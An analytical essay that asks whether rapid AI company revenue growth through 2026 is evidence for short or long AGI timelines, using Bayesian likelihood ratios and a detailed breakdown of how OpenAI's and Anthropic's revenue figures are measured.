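# Why fast AI revenue growth is compatible with both short and long AI timelines

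## The question and the terms it needs

AI timelines are estimates of when artificial intelligence will reach some stated level of ability. Forecasters base them on test scores, the computing power used in training, expert surveys, and the revenue of the companies that sell AI. That revenue has grown severalfold each year since 2023. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined revenue of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) was running at about $105 billion a year in August 2026.

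Forecasters can trust the same revenue trend and still reach timelines nearly two decades apart. In one argument that circulated in 2026, extending Anthropic's revenue growth of roughly tenfold a year leads to a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that can do what people can do) before the end of 2028. Erdil (2025), writing for the research institute Epoch AI in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, also started from revenue but forecast AGI about twenty years out. He called revenue trends "probably the most reliable to look at" among the trends a forecaster might extend.

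The debate continued as growth accelerated. In May 2026 Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, argued that very long timelines now require revenue growth to slow dramatically, and that anyone who expects such a slowdown has the burden of proof. Yarrow Bouchard replied underneath that the growth was "compatible with several different explanations", including an investment bubble and narrow AI products that earn good money without leading to AGI. You and Bye call the acceleration of 2026 "simply astonishing" and say it could reflect either a temporary spurt from AI that writes software or an industry on its way to automating the whole economy.

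### Timelines to what?

A forecast date means little unless the reader knows what event it refers to. *AGI* is a poor guide because writers define it so differently. An essay of early 2025, *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, defines it as AI that can cost-effectively replace humans in more than 95% of economic activity, which includes a great deal of physical work. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a much narrower milestone, the Automated Coder, which is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin (2026) gives dates for fully automated AI research. Someone could consistently expect the Automated Coder in 2028 and the replacement of nearly all human work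 in 2050.

From here on, "the milestone" means the one Erdil forecasts, full automation of remote work, where AI can do nearly all the work a person can do at a computer. This includes far more than programming but excludes jobs such as plumbing and nursing. The milestone is useful for reasoning from revenue because employers already pay wages for remote work, so one can at least ask how much AI revenue should accompany its automation.

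*Short timelines* is the view that the milestone will arrive within about five years, by about 2031. *Long timelines* is the view that it is more than about fifteen years away, after about 2041. The years between are the *middle case*. These terms describe views rather than groups of forecasters, since most forecasters spread their probability over all three. For example, Erdil's median falls under long timelines, but he gave about a 30% chance of the milestone arriving within ten years.

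The milestone concerns what AI is able to do, not how widely it is used. An AI that can do an accountant's job won't immediately replace accountants. *Diffusion* is the spread of an existing capability to more users, firms and tasks. You and Bye distinguish capability from diffusion when they ask where the revenue growth comes from. Part of it comes from better models and part from more people finding uses for existing ones. They expect that if model progress stopped, revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while through diffusion alone.

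Revenue can also lag behind technical progress. *What Indicators Should We Watch* points out that inertia, regulation and entrenched interests could slow adoption without this being a sign of slow progress in the technology, at least as long as the same obstacles don't hamper AI development itself. Because revenue can be either ahead of progress or behind it, nobody can infer the state of the technology directly from a sales figure.

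### Why forecasters watch revenue

Revenue gets so much attention despite that gap largely because the alternatives are unsatisfying. Schubert compares the subject with climate change, which has a natural measure in temperature, whereas AI progress has none. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Bio Anchors*, probably the best-known early attempt to supply one, compared projections of computing power with estimates of how much computing the human brain does. Its median estimate for when it would become feasible to train transformative AI was about 2052. But the estimate moved by several decades depending on whether one likened training an AI to a human lifetime of learning or to the whole of evolution, and it isn't obvious how to settle that.

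Benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers score AI models, are a more direct measure, but they mostly cover well-defined tasks with checkable answers. Erdil objects that no benchmark captures the ability to automate remote work, so a forecaster who extends a benchmark trend doesn't know which score corresponds to that ability. Erdil also tried an economic measure, the share of US income that goes to workers, and found that extending its trend would put the milestone a century or more away.

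Revenue looks better on both counts. It is hard to game, because training a model towards a test is much easier than getting thousands of businesses to keep paying for something that doesn't help them. It is also measured in dollars, so forecasters can compare it with wages and the output of the world economy. Schubert adds that claims of hype are more convincing when applied to share prices and investment than to consumption, since customers who use a product every day have a fair idea of what it is worth. Wiblin similarly says that AI was mostly a toy for him three or four years ago, but that people don't spend tens of billions of dollars on something they find useless.

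In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, the AI Futures Project added revenue to its forecasting model as one of three ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. The other two are the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The forecasters, who expect the Automated Coder soon, gave uplift the most weight, mainly because they have a clearer idea of how much uplift would go with an Automated Coder than of how much revenue would.

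### How an observation moves a belief

Suppose someone is waiting for a bus on a morning when there has been talk of a strike. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Before looking down the road, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the drivers are on strike and an 80% chance that service is normal. These are her *priors*, the probabilities she gives to each view before taking into account what she sees. The odds of a strike are therefore 1 to 4.

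Ten minutes pass without a bus. The chance of that is 90% on a strike day, because a few drivers still turn up, and 30% on a normal day, because the service is unreliable. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observation if one view is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. Here it is 90% divided by 30%, or 3. To update, she multiplies her prior odds of 1 to 4 by this ratio and gets 3 to 4, which makes the probability of a strike 3/7, or about 43%. That is her *posterior*, the probability she gives to the view after accounting for the observation.

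With *S* and *L* for the two views and *E* for the observation, the rule is:

P(S given E) / P(L given E) = [P(S) / P(L)] × [P(E given S) / P(E given L)]

The left side is the posterior odds, and the right side is the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, by which P(S given E) equals P(S) × P(E given S) / P(E), and likewise for *L*. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E), the overall probability of the observation. This step matters most for the argument about revenue, because people call an observation astonishing when P(E) is low, and the calculation doesn't use P(E).

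Back at the bus stop, a brass band marches past. She would have put the chance of this at one in a thousand on any given morning, whether or not there was a strike. The band surprises her more than anything else that week, but the likelihood ratio is 1, so her odds on a strike stay at 3 to 4. Suppose instead that striking drivers in this town sometimes hire a band, so that the chance is five in a thousand on a strike day and one in a thousand otherwise. The band is still rare on either kind of day, but the ratio is now 5, which makes it stronger evidence of a strike than the missing bus was.

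AI revenue works the same way. A forecaster in 2024 might have given the growth that followed a 2% chance if timelines were short, and the same chance if they were long (these figures are again invented). The growth should astonish him and change his mind about many things, such as how much businesses will pay for software that writes software, but it should not change his odds between short and long timelines.

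Wiblin says that how far the events of 2026 should shift a forecast "depends on what you were personally predicting would happen". That is right, but a forecaster needs two predictions to work out a ratio, one for the world in which the milestone is near and one for the world in which it is far off. Most people who were surprised by the revenue figures had made only one prediction.

The strength of revenue as evidence also depends on which views are being compared. Wiblin regards the old argument that AI is more or less useless as dead, and revenue growth is a good reason to agree, because it would have been very improbable if customers were getting nothing for their money. But long timelines don't depend on that argument, and Erdil didn't use it, so the same growth can be very weak evidence against them.

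### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The strong form of the claim to test is that revenue growth is no evidence at all about timelines. This means that the probability of seeing such growth if timelines are short, divided by its probability if timelines are long, is exactly 1. This quotient is called the likelihood ratio.

One of the longer replies under *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* comes close to this position with the sentence "Extrapolating revenue growth isn't evidence." The argument is that any growing business, even a chain of sandwich shops, outgrows the world economy if its growth is extrapolated far enough, so an absurd end point can't count in favour of AGI. This seems a fair objection to extrapolation, but it doesn't establish the strong form, because the growth that has already happened is an observation, and one can ask how probable it was on each view without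 extrapolating.

The same reply requires believers in near-term AGI to show that AGI soon is the only, the best or the most likely explanation of the revenue. That is a stricter test than the rule sets, because the odds shift if the growth was somewhat more probable on one view than on the other. Bouchard's word "compatible" sets too low a standard, since evidence can be compatible with a view and still count against it. Ten minutes without a bus was compatible with a normal service, but it still tripled the odds of a strike.

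The weak form is that revenue growth alone shifts the odds a little towards short timelines, and that certain features of the revenue would shift them much more. For example, it would matter whether fast growth continues once the companies are several times larger, and whether customers are handing whole pieces of work over to AI or buying help for employees who still do the work themselves. Wiblin's account fits the weak form reasonably well. He lists rapid revenue growth as one of five developments in 2026 that favour an earlier AGI, and he says that year's evidence on both sides, taken together, brought his forecast forward by about one year.

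The strong form fails if the two probabilities differ at all. A forecaster needs to know how large the difference is, and can find out by comparing the two views in detail before looking at the data. *What Indicators Should We Watch* offers a usable method, which is to write out a slow scenario and a fast one, then look for things that would happen in only one of them. Its slow scenario, in which AI has had no earth-shaking impact by 2035, already contains the line "Fortunes are made, but adoption is uneven", so large revenues by themselves are consistent with it.

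For a revenue figure, the judgement goes in this order:

1. Check what the figure measures. One month's sales scaled up to a year are not a year's sales, and two companies may count the same sale differently.
2. Write down what someone holding each view would have expected, if possible from forecasts older than the figure. After the event it is too easy to remember having seen it coming.
3. Put a probability on the figure under each view, divide one by the other, and multiply the prior odds by the result.
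4. Take apart any projection that carries the trend forward to a date. A projection brings in two assumptions that the figure itself doesn't contain, one about how fast growth will slow and one about how much revenue goes with the milestone.
5. See whether the growth continues as the companies get bigger.
6. Find out what the customers are paying for, and in particular whether the money replaces wages. This takes data that the companies mostly don't put in their headlines.

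## Checking what a revenue figure measures

Until the autumn of 2026, most revenue figures for AI developers came from company announcements and leaks, and outsiders could do little to check them. That changed on 26 October with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An S-1 is the prospectus a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. It reports revenue under accounting rules, so outsiders can use it to check the looser figures that circulated earlier.

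Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports $4.59 billion for 2025, up 1,089% from 2024, which implies about $386 million for that year. It also reports $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026. Anthropic amended its IPO filing on 2 November to add the third quarter, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports $16.96 billion for that quarter, up from $11.56 billion in the second.

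### Run rate or recognised revenue

*Recognised revenue* is what a company books in a stated period under accounting rules. A *run rate* is recent revenue, often one month's, scaled up to a full year. The two figures can differ widely for a fast-growing company, even when both are correct.

You and Bye put Anthropic's run rate at $1 billion at the start of 2025 and $9 billion at the end, and the company booked $4.59 billion in revenue that year. If the run rate had climbed in a straight line, the year's revenue would have been the average of the two, $5 billion. If it had grown by a constant percentage, Anthropic would have spent more of the year at lower run rates, and revenue would have been (9 − 1) / ln 9, or about $3.6 billion. The booked figure lies between these two totals, so it fits the reported run rates well.

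A single quarter allows a closer check because revenue has less time to grow within it. Revenue for the second quarter of 2026, multiplied by four, is $46.2 billion. Wiblin gives a run rate of $47 billion for May, which should be close to the quarter's average because May is its middle month.

The table shows the same comparison for five quarters. The 2025 figures are based on ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). The figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 were calculated by subtraction from totals for longer periods.

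| Quarter | Anthropic's recognised revenue | Times four | Growth on the quarter before | Reported run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $1.38B | $5.5B | | |
| Q4 2025 | $2.05B | $8.2B | 48% | $9B (end of December) |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73B | $18.9B | 131% | over $27B (end of March) |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56B | $46.2B | 144% | $47B (May) |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96B | $67.8B | 47% | $65B (end of July) |

The last row fits less well than the others. The quarter's average run rate of $67.8 billion should match the run rate in about mid-August, but the run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion two weeks earlier. Either the July report was a little high or Anthropic grew slowly in August and September, and we can't tell which from the quarterly total.

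Anthropic's run rates are reliable on the whole, but comparing a run rate with a full year's revenue exaggerates growth. The $47 billion run rate of May 2026 is about ten times the company's 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion, although the run rate itself had risen about fivefold since December.

### How long the window is

Annualised growth is how much revenue would grow in a full year if it kept growing at the same pace. If revenue rises by a factor F in m months, the annualised factor is F^(12/m). A shorter period makes the exponent larger, so errors in the revenue figures or the dates have a greater effect on the result.

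Wiblin warns that his annualised growth figures for Anthropic are averages over very short periods. Growth over five and a half months gives an annual rate of 8,400%, which would make revenue 85 times as large after a year. Growth over the latest three months would make it 116 times as large.

An annualised growth rate calculated from two run rates can depend heavily on their exact dates. Anthropic's run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of December to $47 billion in May, a factor of 5.2. If that took four and a half months, the annualised factor is about 80, but if it took five and a half months, the factor is about 37. Reports of run rates are often vague about which day or month they refer to, so an uncertainty of a few weeks is normal.

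Such a rate is a poor guide to future revenue. Growing 85-fold a year means roughly tripling every quarter, which would have taken Anthropic from $11.56 billion to about $35 billion in the third quarter, but it booked less than half of that.

A single quarter can mislead in the other direction too. Growth of 47% a quarter is about 4.6-fold a year, but revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times what it was a year earlier. In *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Nolan (2026) reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced the quarter's revenue by about $600 million; without them growth would have been 52%. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter for seasonal reasons, and expects growth to pick up in the fourth. Comparing a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier removes seasonal effects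 but is slow to show a change of pace. It seems best to use growth over the full year as the main figure and growth in the latest quarter as a warning that the pace may have changed.

### One company or both

Part of Anthropic's growth came from catching up with and overtaking OpenAI. When a customer switches from OpenAI to Anthropic, Anthropic's revenue rises but total spending on AI does not. You and Bye therefore add the two companies' revenues together. They estimate that the combined run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. That is growth by a factor of 3.1 in 2024, 4.7 in 2025 and, annualised, 7.5 in 2026.

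The last of these is based on a 3.5-fold rise over about seven and a half months, so it shares some of the weakness of Wiblin's figures. Growth may also have slowed within 2026, according to You and Bye, since the combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took around four months to double again. They add that the underlying reports are too uncertain to take this literally.

OpenAI's revenue grew at about the same pace in 2026 as before. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) estimates growth of 3.2 times a year from the end of 2023 to August 2025, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue nearly three times that of a year earlier. Almost all of the 2026 acceleration therefore came from Anthropic, whose revenue grew twelvefold.

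Adding the companies' revenue together also makes the slowdown smaller, though it doesn't remove it. OpenAI booked $6.7 billion in the second quarter, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). The two companies' combined revenue therefore rose from about $18.3 billion to $27.0 billion, which is 48% in the quarter, or 4.8-fold at an annual rate.

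The two companies' revenue is still not the whole industry's. You and Bye cite an estimate by the research newsletter Exponential View that generative AI as a whole was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026, after removing double-counted sales. But the other dedicated model developers each earned less than $1 billion a year when last reported, so the two companies receive most of what customers pay for frontier models.

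### Who books the cloud sale

Many businesses buy AI models through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the AI developer. Suppose a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $16. The developer can record $100 of revenue and $16 of costs, which is called *gross booking*, or $84 of revenue, which is called *net booking*, and its profit is the same under both methods.

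Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through partners as revenue. According to You and Bye, OpenAI counts only the share it receives, though some press accounts say it leaves those sales out altogether. This difference caused confusion in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) cited people familiar with the company's finances. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put the figure at $50 billion, although OpenAI had not lost any customers in between. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by Business Standard, that the gap arose mainly from an attempt to make OpenAI's figure comparable with Anthropic's.

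Either figure can be used to measure growth if used consistently, but switching from one to the other partway through a series distorts the growth rate. OpenAI began 2026 with a run rate of about $20 billion. Using $50 billion for September, the run rate grew 2.5-fold in nine months, or 3.4-fold at an annual rate. Using $70 billion, it grew 5.3-fold at an annual rate, and the difference is entirely due to bookkeeping.

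The estimate of $105 billion for the two companies may contain a small error of this kind. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*, a summary of Financial Times reporting, indicates that the $40 billion reported for OpenAI in August was already grossed up, whereas the start-of-year figure probably was not. OpenAI's quarterly revenue limits how large the error could be. If September ran at $50 billion a year, it would account for about $4.2 billion of the quarter's $10 billion, so July and August would have averaged about $35 billion a year. Using $35 billion instead of $40 billion lowers the combined run rate to $100 billion and its annualised growth in 2026 from 7.5 times to about 7 times.

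Booking Anthropic's revenue net of partner fees would reduce it by about 8% on one estimate and at least 17% on another. Cloud partners brought in 48% of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). The Reuters analysis puts the fee at about 16% of each dollar earned that way, which would be 8% of total revenue. But the filing also shows that first-half fees to all channel partners rose by $2.7 billion from the year before, and that increase alone equals 17% of revenue for the half-year. The estimates may differ because the fees in the filing cover other partners or because the terms changed after the year that Reuters examined.

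Even the larger deduction changes the growth rate only a little. Subtracting 17% from revenue for the third quarter of 2026, and nothing from the figure a year earlier, would reduce Anthropic's growth from about 12-fold to about 10-fold.

### Where the number comes from

The full-year accounts in an S-1 must be audited. The quarterly accounts don't have to be, but investors can sue a company that misstates them in a prospectus. An executive's public statement carries less legal risk, and a reporter's unnamed source may not know exactly what a figure covers.

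The leaks have been fairly accurate. In *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO as half-year revenue hits $16.3bn*, Dina (2026) mentions a Financial Times report that Anthropic had told investors its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, and the amended filing put it at $16.96 billion. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, but its audited accounts for 2025 leaked. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, says they show revenue of $13.07 billion, and treats the figure as reported rather than filed. OpenAI's announced run rate rose from about $6 billion to $20 billion over the year, which implies revenue of between $11.6 billion and $13 billion by the same method as for Anthropic, so the accounts roughly match the announcements.

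The $70 billion report fits this pattern. The source seems to have passed on a real number, but its definition was lost. A second anonymous source with the same investor documents would have confirmed the number.

Statistical error bars may not reveal a change in how revenue is defined. Epoch AI rates each revenue report as "Confident" or "Likely" depending on its source, and gives a 90% interval of 3.0 to 3.4 for OpenAI's annual growth up to August 2025. The interval reflects how far the reports scatter around a smooth curve. If every report after a certain date used a new definition, the curve would bend and the interval could stay narrow.

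### Customers who are also investors

In *circular financing*, companies that fund a business also trade with it, so the same money can go out as investment and come back as sales. If much AI revenue came from such deals, it would be weak evidence of what customers think AI is worth.

Anthropic has close financial ties to its suppliers. Its S-1 describes the cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, Hindustan Times reports, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through 2036 and $114.5 billion with Google through 2033. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of stock privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has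 pared gains since* (2026). Several of these companies supply the computing power that Anthropic will spend the money on.

Amazon's investment in Anthropic counts as capital for Anthropic, not revenue. When Anthropic spends that money on Amazon's computing, it becomes revenue for Amazon. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud, by contrast, pays with its own money. The circular flow of investment therefore inflates the sales of cloud providers and chipmakers much more than Anthropic's.

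Anthropic's revenue would be circular where an investor buys Claude for its own use. The reports on the filing don't give a figure for this, but they contain enough to estimate a rough upper limit, at least for the largest accounts. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that the top five customers brought in about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If all five were investors spending Anthropic's own money, and there was no such spending a year earlier, excluding it would reduce revenue for the nine months from $33.2 billion to $24.9 billion, and year-on-year growth from 13-fold to just under 10-fold.

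Some start-ups spend venture capital on AI because investors expect them to, which is a looser kind of circularity that no filing would reveal. Anthropic also estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in 2026 came from customers who broke its rules, and Mint suggests that these probably include other AI developers training their models on Claude's answers. Such sales are real, but they would shrink if the AI boom ended.

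### The growth figure to use

The best single figure is the growth in OpenAI and Anthropic's combined recognised revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 they booked about $27.0 billion, 5.6 times the roughly $4.8 billion they booked in the same quarter of 2025. The OpenAI part of this comes from an unnamed source and relies on the phrase "nearly threefold", so the multiple is not precise to one decimal place.

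Most other ways of measuring give somewhat lower results. The latest quarter alone implies growth of 4.8 times a year, and You and Bye's run rates imply an average of about 4.5 times a year since the start of 2024. Deducting the larger estimate of cloud fees from Anthropic's latest quarter lowers the figure from 5.6 to about 5. Deducting the top five customers as well, which surely goes too far, lowers it to a little over 4. The corrected run rates for 2026 up to August give a higher figure, about 7.

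The combined revenue of the two companies grew about fivefold a year, with a plausible range of fourfold to sevenfold. The range reflects uncertainty about growth up to September 2026 and doesn't account for how growth might change afterward.

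## What each view predicts about revenue

Revenue growth of about fivefold a year is evidence for short or long timelines only if people who hold those views expected different growth rates. Few of them wrote down a number beforehand. Most forecasts with dates attached come from analysts and AI companies. Many explanations of why the growth fits short or long timelines appeared only after it happened.

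### The revenue path behind AI 2027

The best-known detailed account of short timelines is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, the fictional company OpenBrain builds AI that speeds up the company's AI research, and progress then accelerates sharply. This takes enormous computing power, so the forecasting firm FutureSearch, which co-wrote parts of the scenario, examined whether a real company could earn enough to pay for it.

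In FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027*, OpenAI's revenue run rate grows from about $7 billion in early 2025 to just under $100 billion in mid-2027, roughly tripling each year. Consumer subscriptions grow almost fourfold over the whole period, and sales of assistants to businesses grow nearly eightfold. The rest comes from *agents*, AI systems that carry out whole tasks or jobs with little supervision. Revenue from agents rises from $0.5 billion to $62.6 billion, about two thirds of the total.

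FutureSearch took the scenario as given and worked out how much money it would need. The firm published its actual expectations separately in *OpenAI Revenue, Losses, and Profitability in 2026* (May 2025). Its median forecast for mid-2027 was $39 billion, which means roughly doubling each year, with an 80% interval of $11 billion to $70 billion. So the path that fits *AI 2027* was well above what the same forecasters thought likely.

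Total revenue is about 2.5 times as high on the *AI 2027* path as in the median forecast, but agent revenue is 17 times as high ($62.6 billion against $3.7 billion). Agent revenue would therefore have been a much better indicator than total revenue of which future was arriving.

The AI Futures Project only began estimating dates from revenue in August 2026. Most of the growth had happened by then, so its revenue model can't count as a prediction of that growth.

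### What slow diffusion implies

The *slow-diffusion view* is that AI's effects will arrive over decades because adoption and reorganisation are slow. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set it out in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products each have their own speed limit. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they aren't claiming that AI will matter little. They call slow transformation the median outcome but give no probabilities for it.

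The thesis doesn't include a revenue forecast either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe its core as a long causal chain between better AI and effects on society, and say that no specific impact is essential to the thesis. They call AI's social effects over the next three to five years "anyone's guess", even considering only current capabilities. They also say that readers who found the thesis more convincing after the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 may have misunderstood it. The same presumably applies to readers who found it less convincing after Anthropic's sales grew rapidly.

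Narayanan's slide presentation, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, divides diffusion into early adoption and adaptation. With AI code editors, for example, individuals first make simple apps, and software becomes extremely personalised only later. Customers start paying during early adoption, long before they have reorganised anything, so the view seems compatible with AI companies collecting a lot of revenue while the effects on the wider economy remain small.

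*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that the companies producing AI models have grown extremely fast, while most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The effects on employment and overall productivity appear small so far.

But the revenue is in some tension with the way Narayanan and Kapoor measure adoption. In a passage from their essay quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they note that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this came to only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They conclude that adoption is slower than popular accounts suggest and may be no faster than for past technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that such arguments depend on "somewhat twisted choices of relative measure". Whether or not that is fair, hours of use are a better measure than a count of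 people who have tried a chatbot. Revenue also partly reflects the amount of use, because many customers pay for what they use. Measured by the amount of use rather than the number of users, diffusion has sped up a lot since 2024.

It is hard to tell from sales how much AI adoption has sped up. An agent that works on a problem for an hour can use far more computing than a chatbot that answers one question, so a customer's bill can rise much faster than the share of its work that involves AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that adoption and productivity figures "cut both ways". Very fast uptake suggests low barriers to adoption, while the lack of an economy-wide effect could reflect slow integration or the start of a *productivity J-curve*, in which firms bear the cost of reorganising before they see the gains.

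### Profitable tools and investment bubbles

AI companies may instead be selling excellent tools for a few kinds of work, especially programming, that won't develop into AI that can do nearly everything. On this view, revenue should rise quickly as customers adopt the tools, then flatten once most have them.

You and Bye describe how this could have produced the acceleration of 2026. Coding agents may have become good enough to be worth paying for around the time Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in late 2025. Something similar happened with ChatGPT. OpenAI's revenue rose from $28 million in 2022 to an annualised $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. The account is plausible, but it was offered in August 2026, after the acceleration. Before that, it wasn't clear what revenue figure would have led people who held the narrow-tools view to admit they were wrong.

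The bubble view did better here, because people worried about a bubble compared revenue with a target. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*, written shortly after a November 2025 US Census Bureau survey, called demand for generative AI "surprisingly flimsy". It estimated that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. It also cited a JPMorgan Chase estimate that planned investment in AI infrastructure would need about $650 billion a year in AI revenue to be worthwhile, compared with about $50 billion at the time.

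Exponential View estimated that the industry's revenue had reached $175 billion a year by June 2026. Azeem Azhar, the newsletter's founder, says in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript* that the total includes what AI developers spend on training through cloud companies, so it may not be exactly comparable to the $50 billion. Still, demand was substantial. It may not be enough to repay the investment, since $175 billion is only about a quarter of what JPMorgan Chase thought necessary.

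A bubble would also be weak evidence about timelines. In *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (Epoch AI, late 2025), Greg Burnham points out that several past technology booms ended in busts simply because the technology paid off later than investors had expected. Revenue could triple every year and still disappoint lenders who were counting on more. According to Derek Thompson's summary, Narayanan and Kapoor regard bubbles as normal for a new technology and give the railways as an example. Railways transformed the economy and ruined many of their investors, and AI could do both on either a short or a long timeline.

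### Why long timelines leave room for fast growth

The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, so it could triple with about $4 billion of new sales, while tripling from $105 billion takes another $210 billion. Fast growth from a small base is rare, but it doesn't require a technology that replaces workers. Burnham found four US companies in the past fifty years whose revenue grew from under $1 billion to over $10 billion in three years: Google, Uber, the vaccine maker Moderna during the pandemic, and Cheniere Energy during the natural gas boom.

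Existing models may also have much unused value. If so, revenue can grow for years as customers discover what the models can do, even without further progress towards the milestone. You and Bye suggest that if the two companies pass $300 billion a year by August 2027 and AI then stops improving, it will still eventually be a trillion-dollar industry.

Over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from model versions released within the previous six months, according to a figure from its prospectus highlighted by OnlyCFO (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1*. This shows that customers move to new versions quickly, but not how much less they would have spent without them. A customer who would have been happy with last year's model will usually switch to the new one if the price is similar. So customers could still have been mainly catching up with what older models could do, even though they bought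 newer ones.

Burnham made a rough estimate of how much revenue is available from AI that merely helps people work. He starts with a world economy of about $110 trillion. Epoch AI had previously estimated that about a third of US work tasks can be done remotely, and the share is probably lower elsewhere, so he takes 20% of world output, or $22 trillion. He then supposes that OpenAI's current and near-term products make this work 10% more productive, and that OpenAI captures 10% of the resulting value:

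$110 trillion × 20% × 10% × 10% = $220 billion a year

Burnham calls the inputs speculative. Estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary widely, and some are negative. Because the inputs are multiplied together, modest changes in them make a large difference. Revenue is $55 billion if AI raises productivity by 5% and AI companies capture 5% of the gain, but $880 billion if both figures are 20%. The share captured has at least some support, since Burnham cites an estimate that consumers gain about ten times as much from AI as they pay for it.

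OpenAI and Anthropic together booked $27.0 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate, which is about half of Burnham's figure. If they captured 10% of the value they created, that value was about $1.1 trillion a year, roughly the gain from making all remote-compatible work 5% more productive. AI systems can raise productivity by that much without being able to do anyone's whole job.

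The essay by Narayanan and Kapoor gives a way to convert this into hours. They equate AI use in 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours with a productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which assumes that AI makes an hour of work 25% more productive. At that rate, a 5% gain in remote-compatible work requires using AI for about a fifth of it. Remote-compatible work is about a fifth of the economy, so this comes to roughly 4% of all work, just above their upper estimate of 3.5% for the US in August 2024.

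Even an estimated gain of 5% may be too high. A benefit of $1.1 trillion is about 1% of world output, so one might expect some sign of it in productivity statistics. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) reports that Apollo Global's chief economist finds none, and that he says AI has had no financial payoff for American companies outside the technology sector. Perhaps customers are paying for benefits they expect later, or AI companies capture well over 10% of the value. If they capture 30%, the same revenue implies a productivity gain of only 1.6%.

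However, if the two companies' revenue grew fivefold again, to $540 billion, Burnham's estimate would imply, at a 10% share, a 25% productivity gain across all the world's remote-compatible work. Long timelines fit the growth up to 2026 well, but they would fit another year or two of growth at that rate much less well.

### More customers or more spending

Revenue can grow because more customers buy AI or because each customer spends more. Anthropic's prospectus lets us roughly separate the two. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports a *net revenue retention* rate of about 900% as of September 2026. For every $100 that existing customers spent a year earlier, they now spend about $900 as a group, including those who cut back or left.

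Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12.3 times what it was a year before. If the retention rate covers the same period and all customers, existing customers' spending grew 9-fold, and new customers raised the total by a further factor of about 1.4. Existing customers would then account for about 70% of the dollar increase. This is approximate, because the prospectus may define the rate over a different period or leave out some customers, but existing customers would still account for most of the increase even if the estimate were off by a fair amount.

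More than 11,900 customers brought in at least $100,000 each in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 the year before, but most of them need not be new customers. An existing customer that spent $12,000 one year and nine times as much the next would also join this count.

The retention rate is effectively an average, as OnlyCFO warns, so a few very large accounts can raise it far above the rate for a typical customer. It also counts a software company that builds Claude into its own product as a single customer, however many people use the product. Part of the increase in spending per customer may therefore come from more people using AI through such products.

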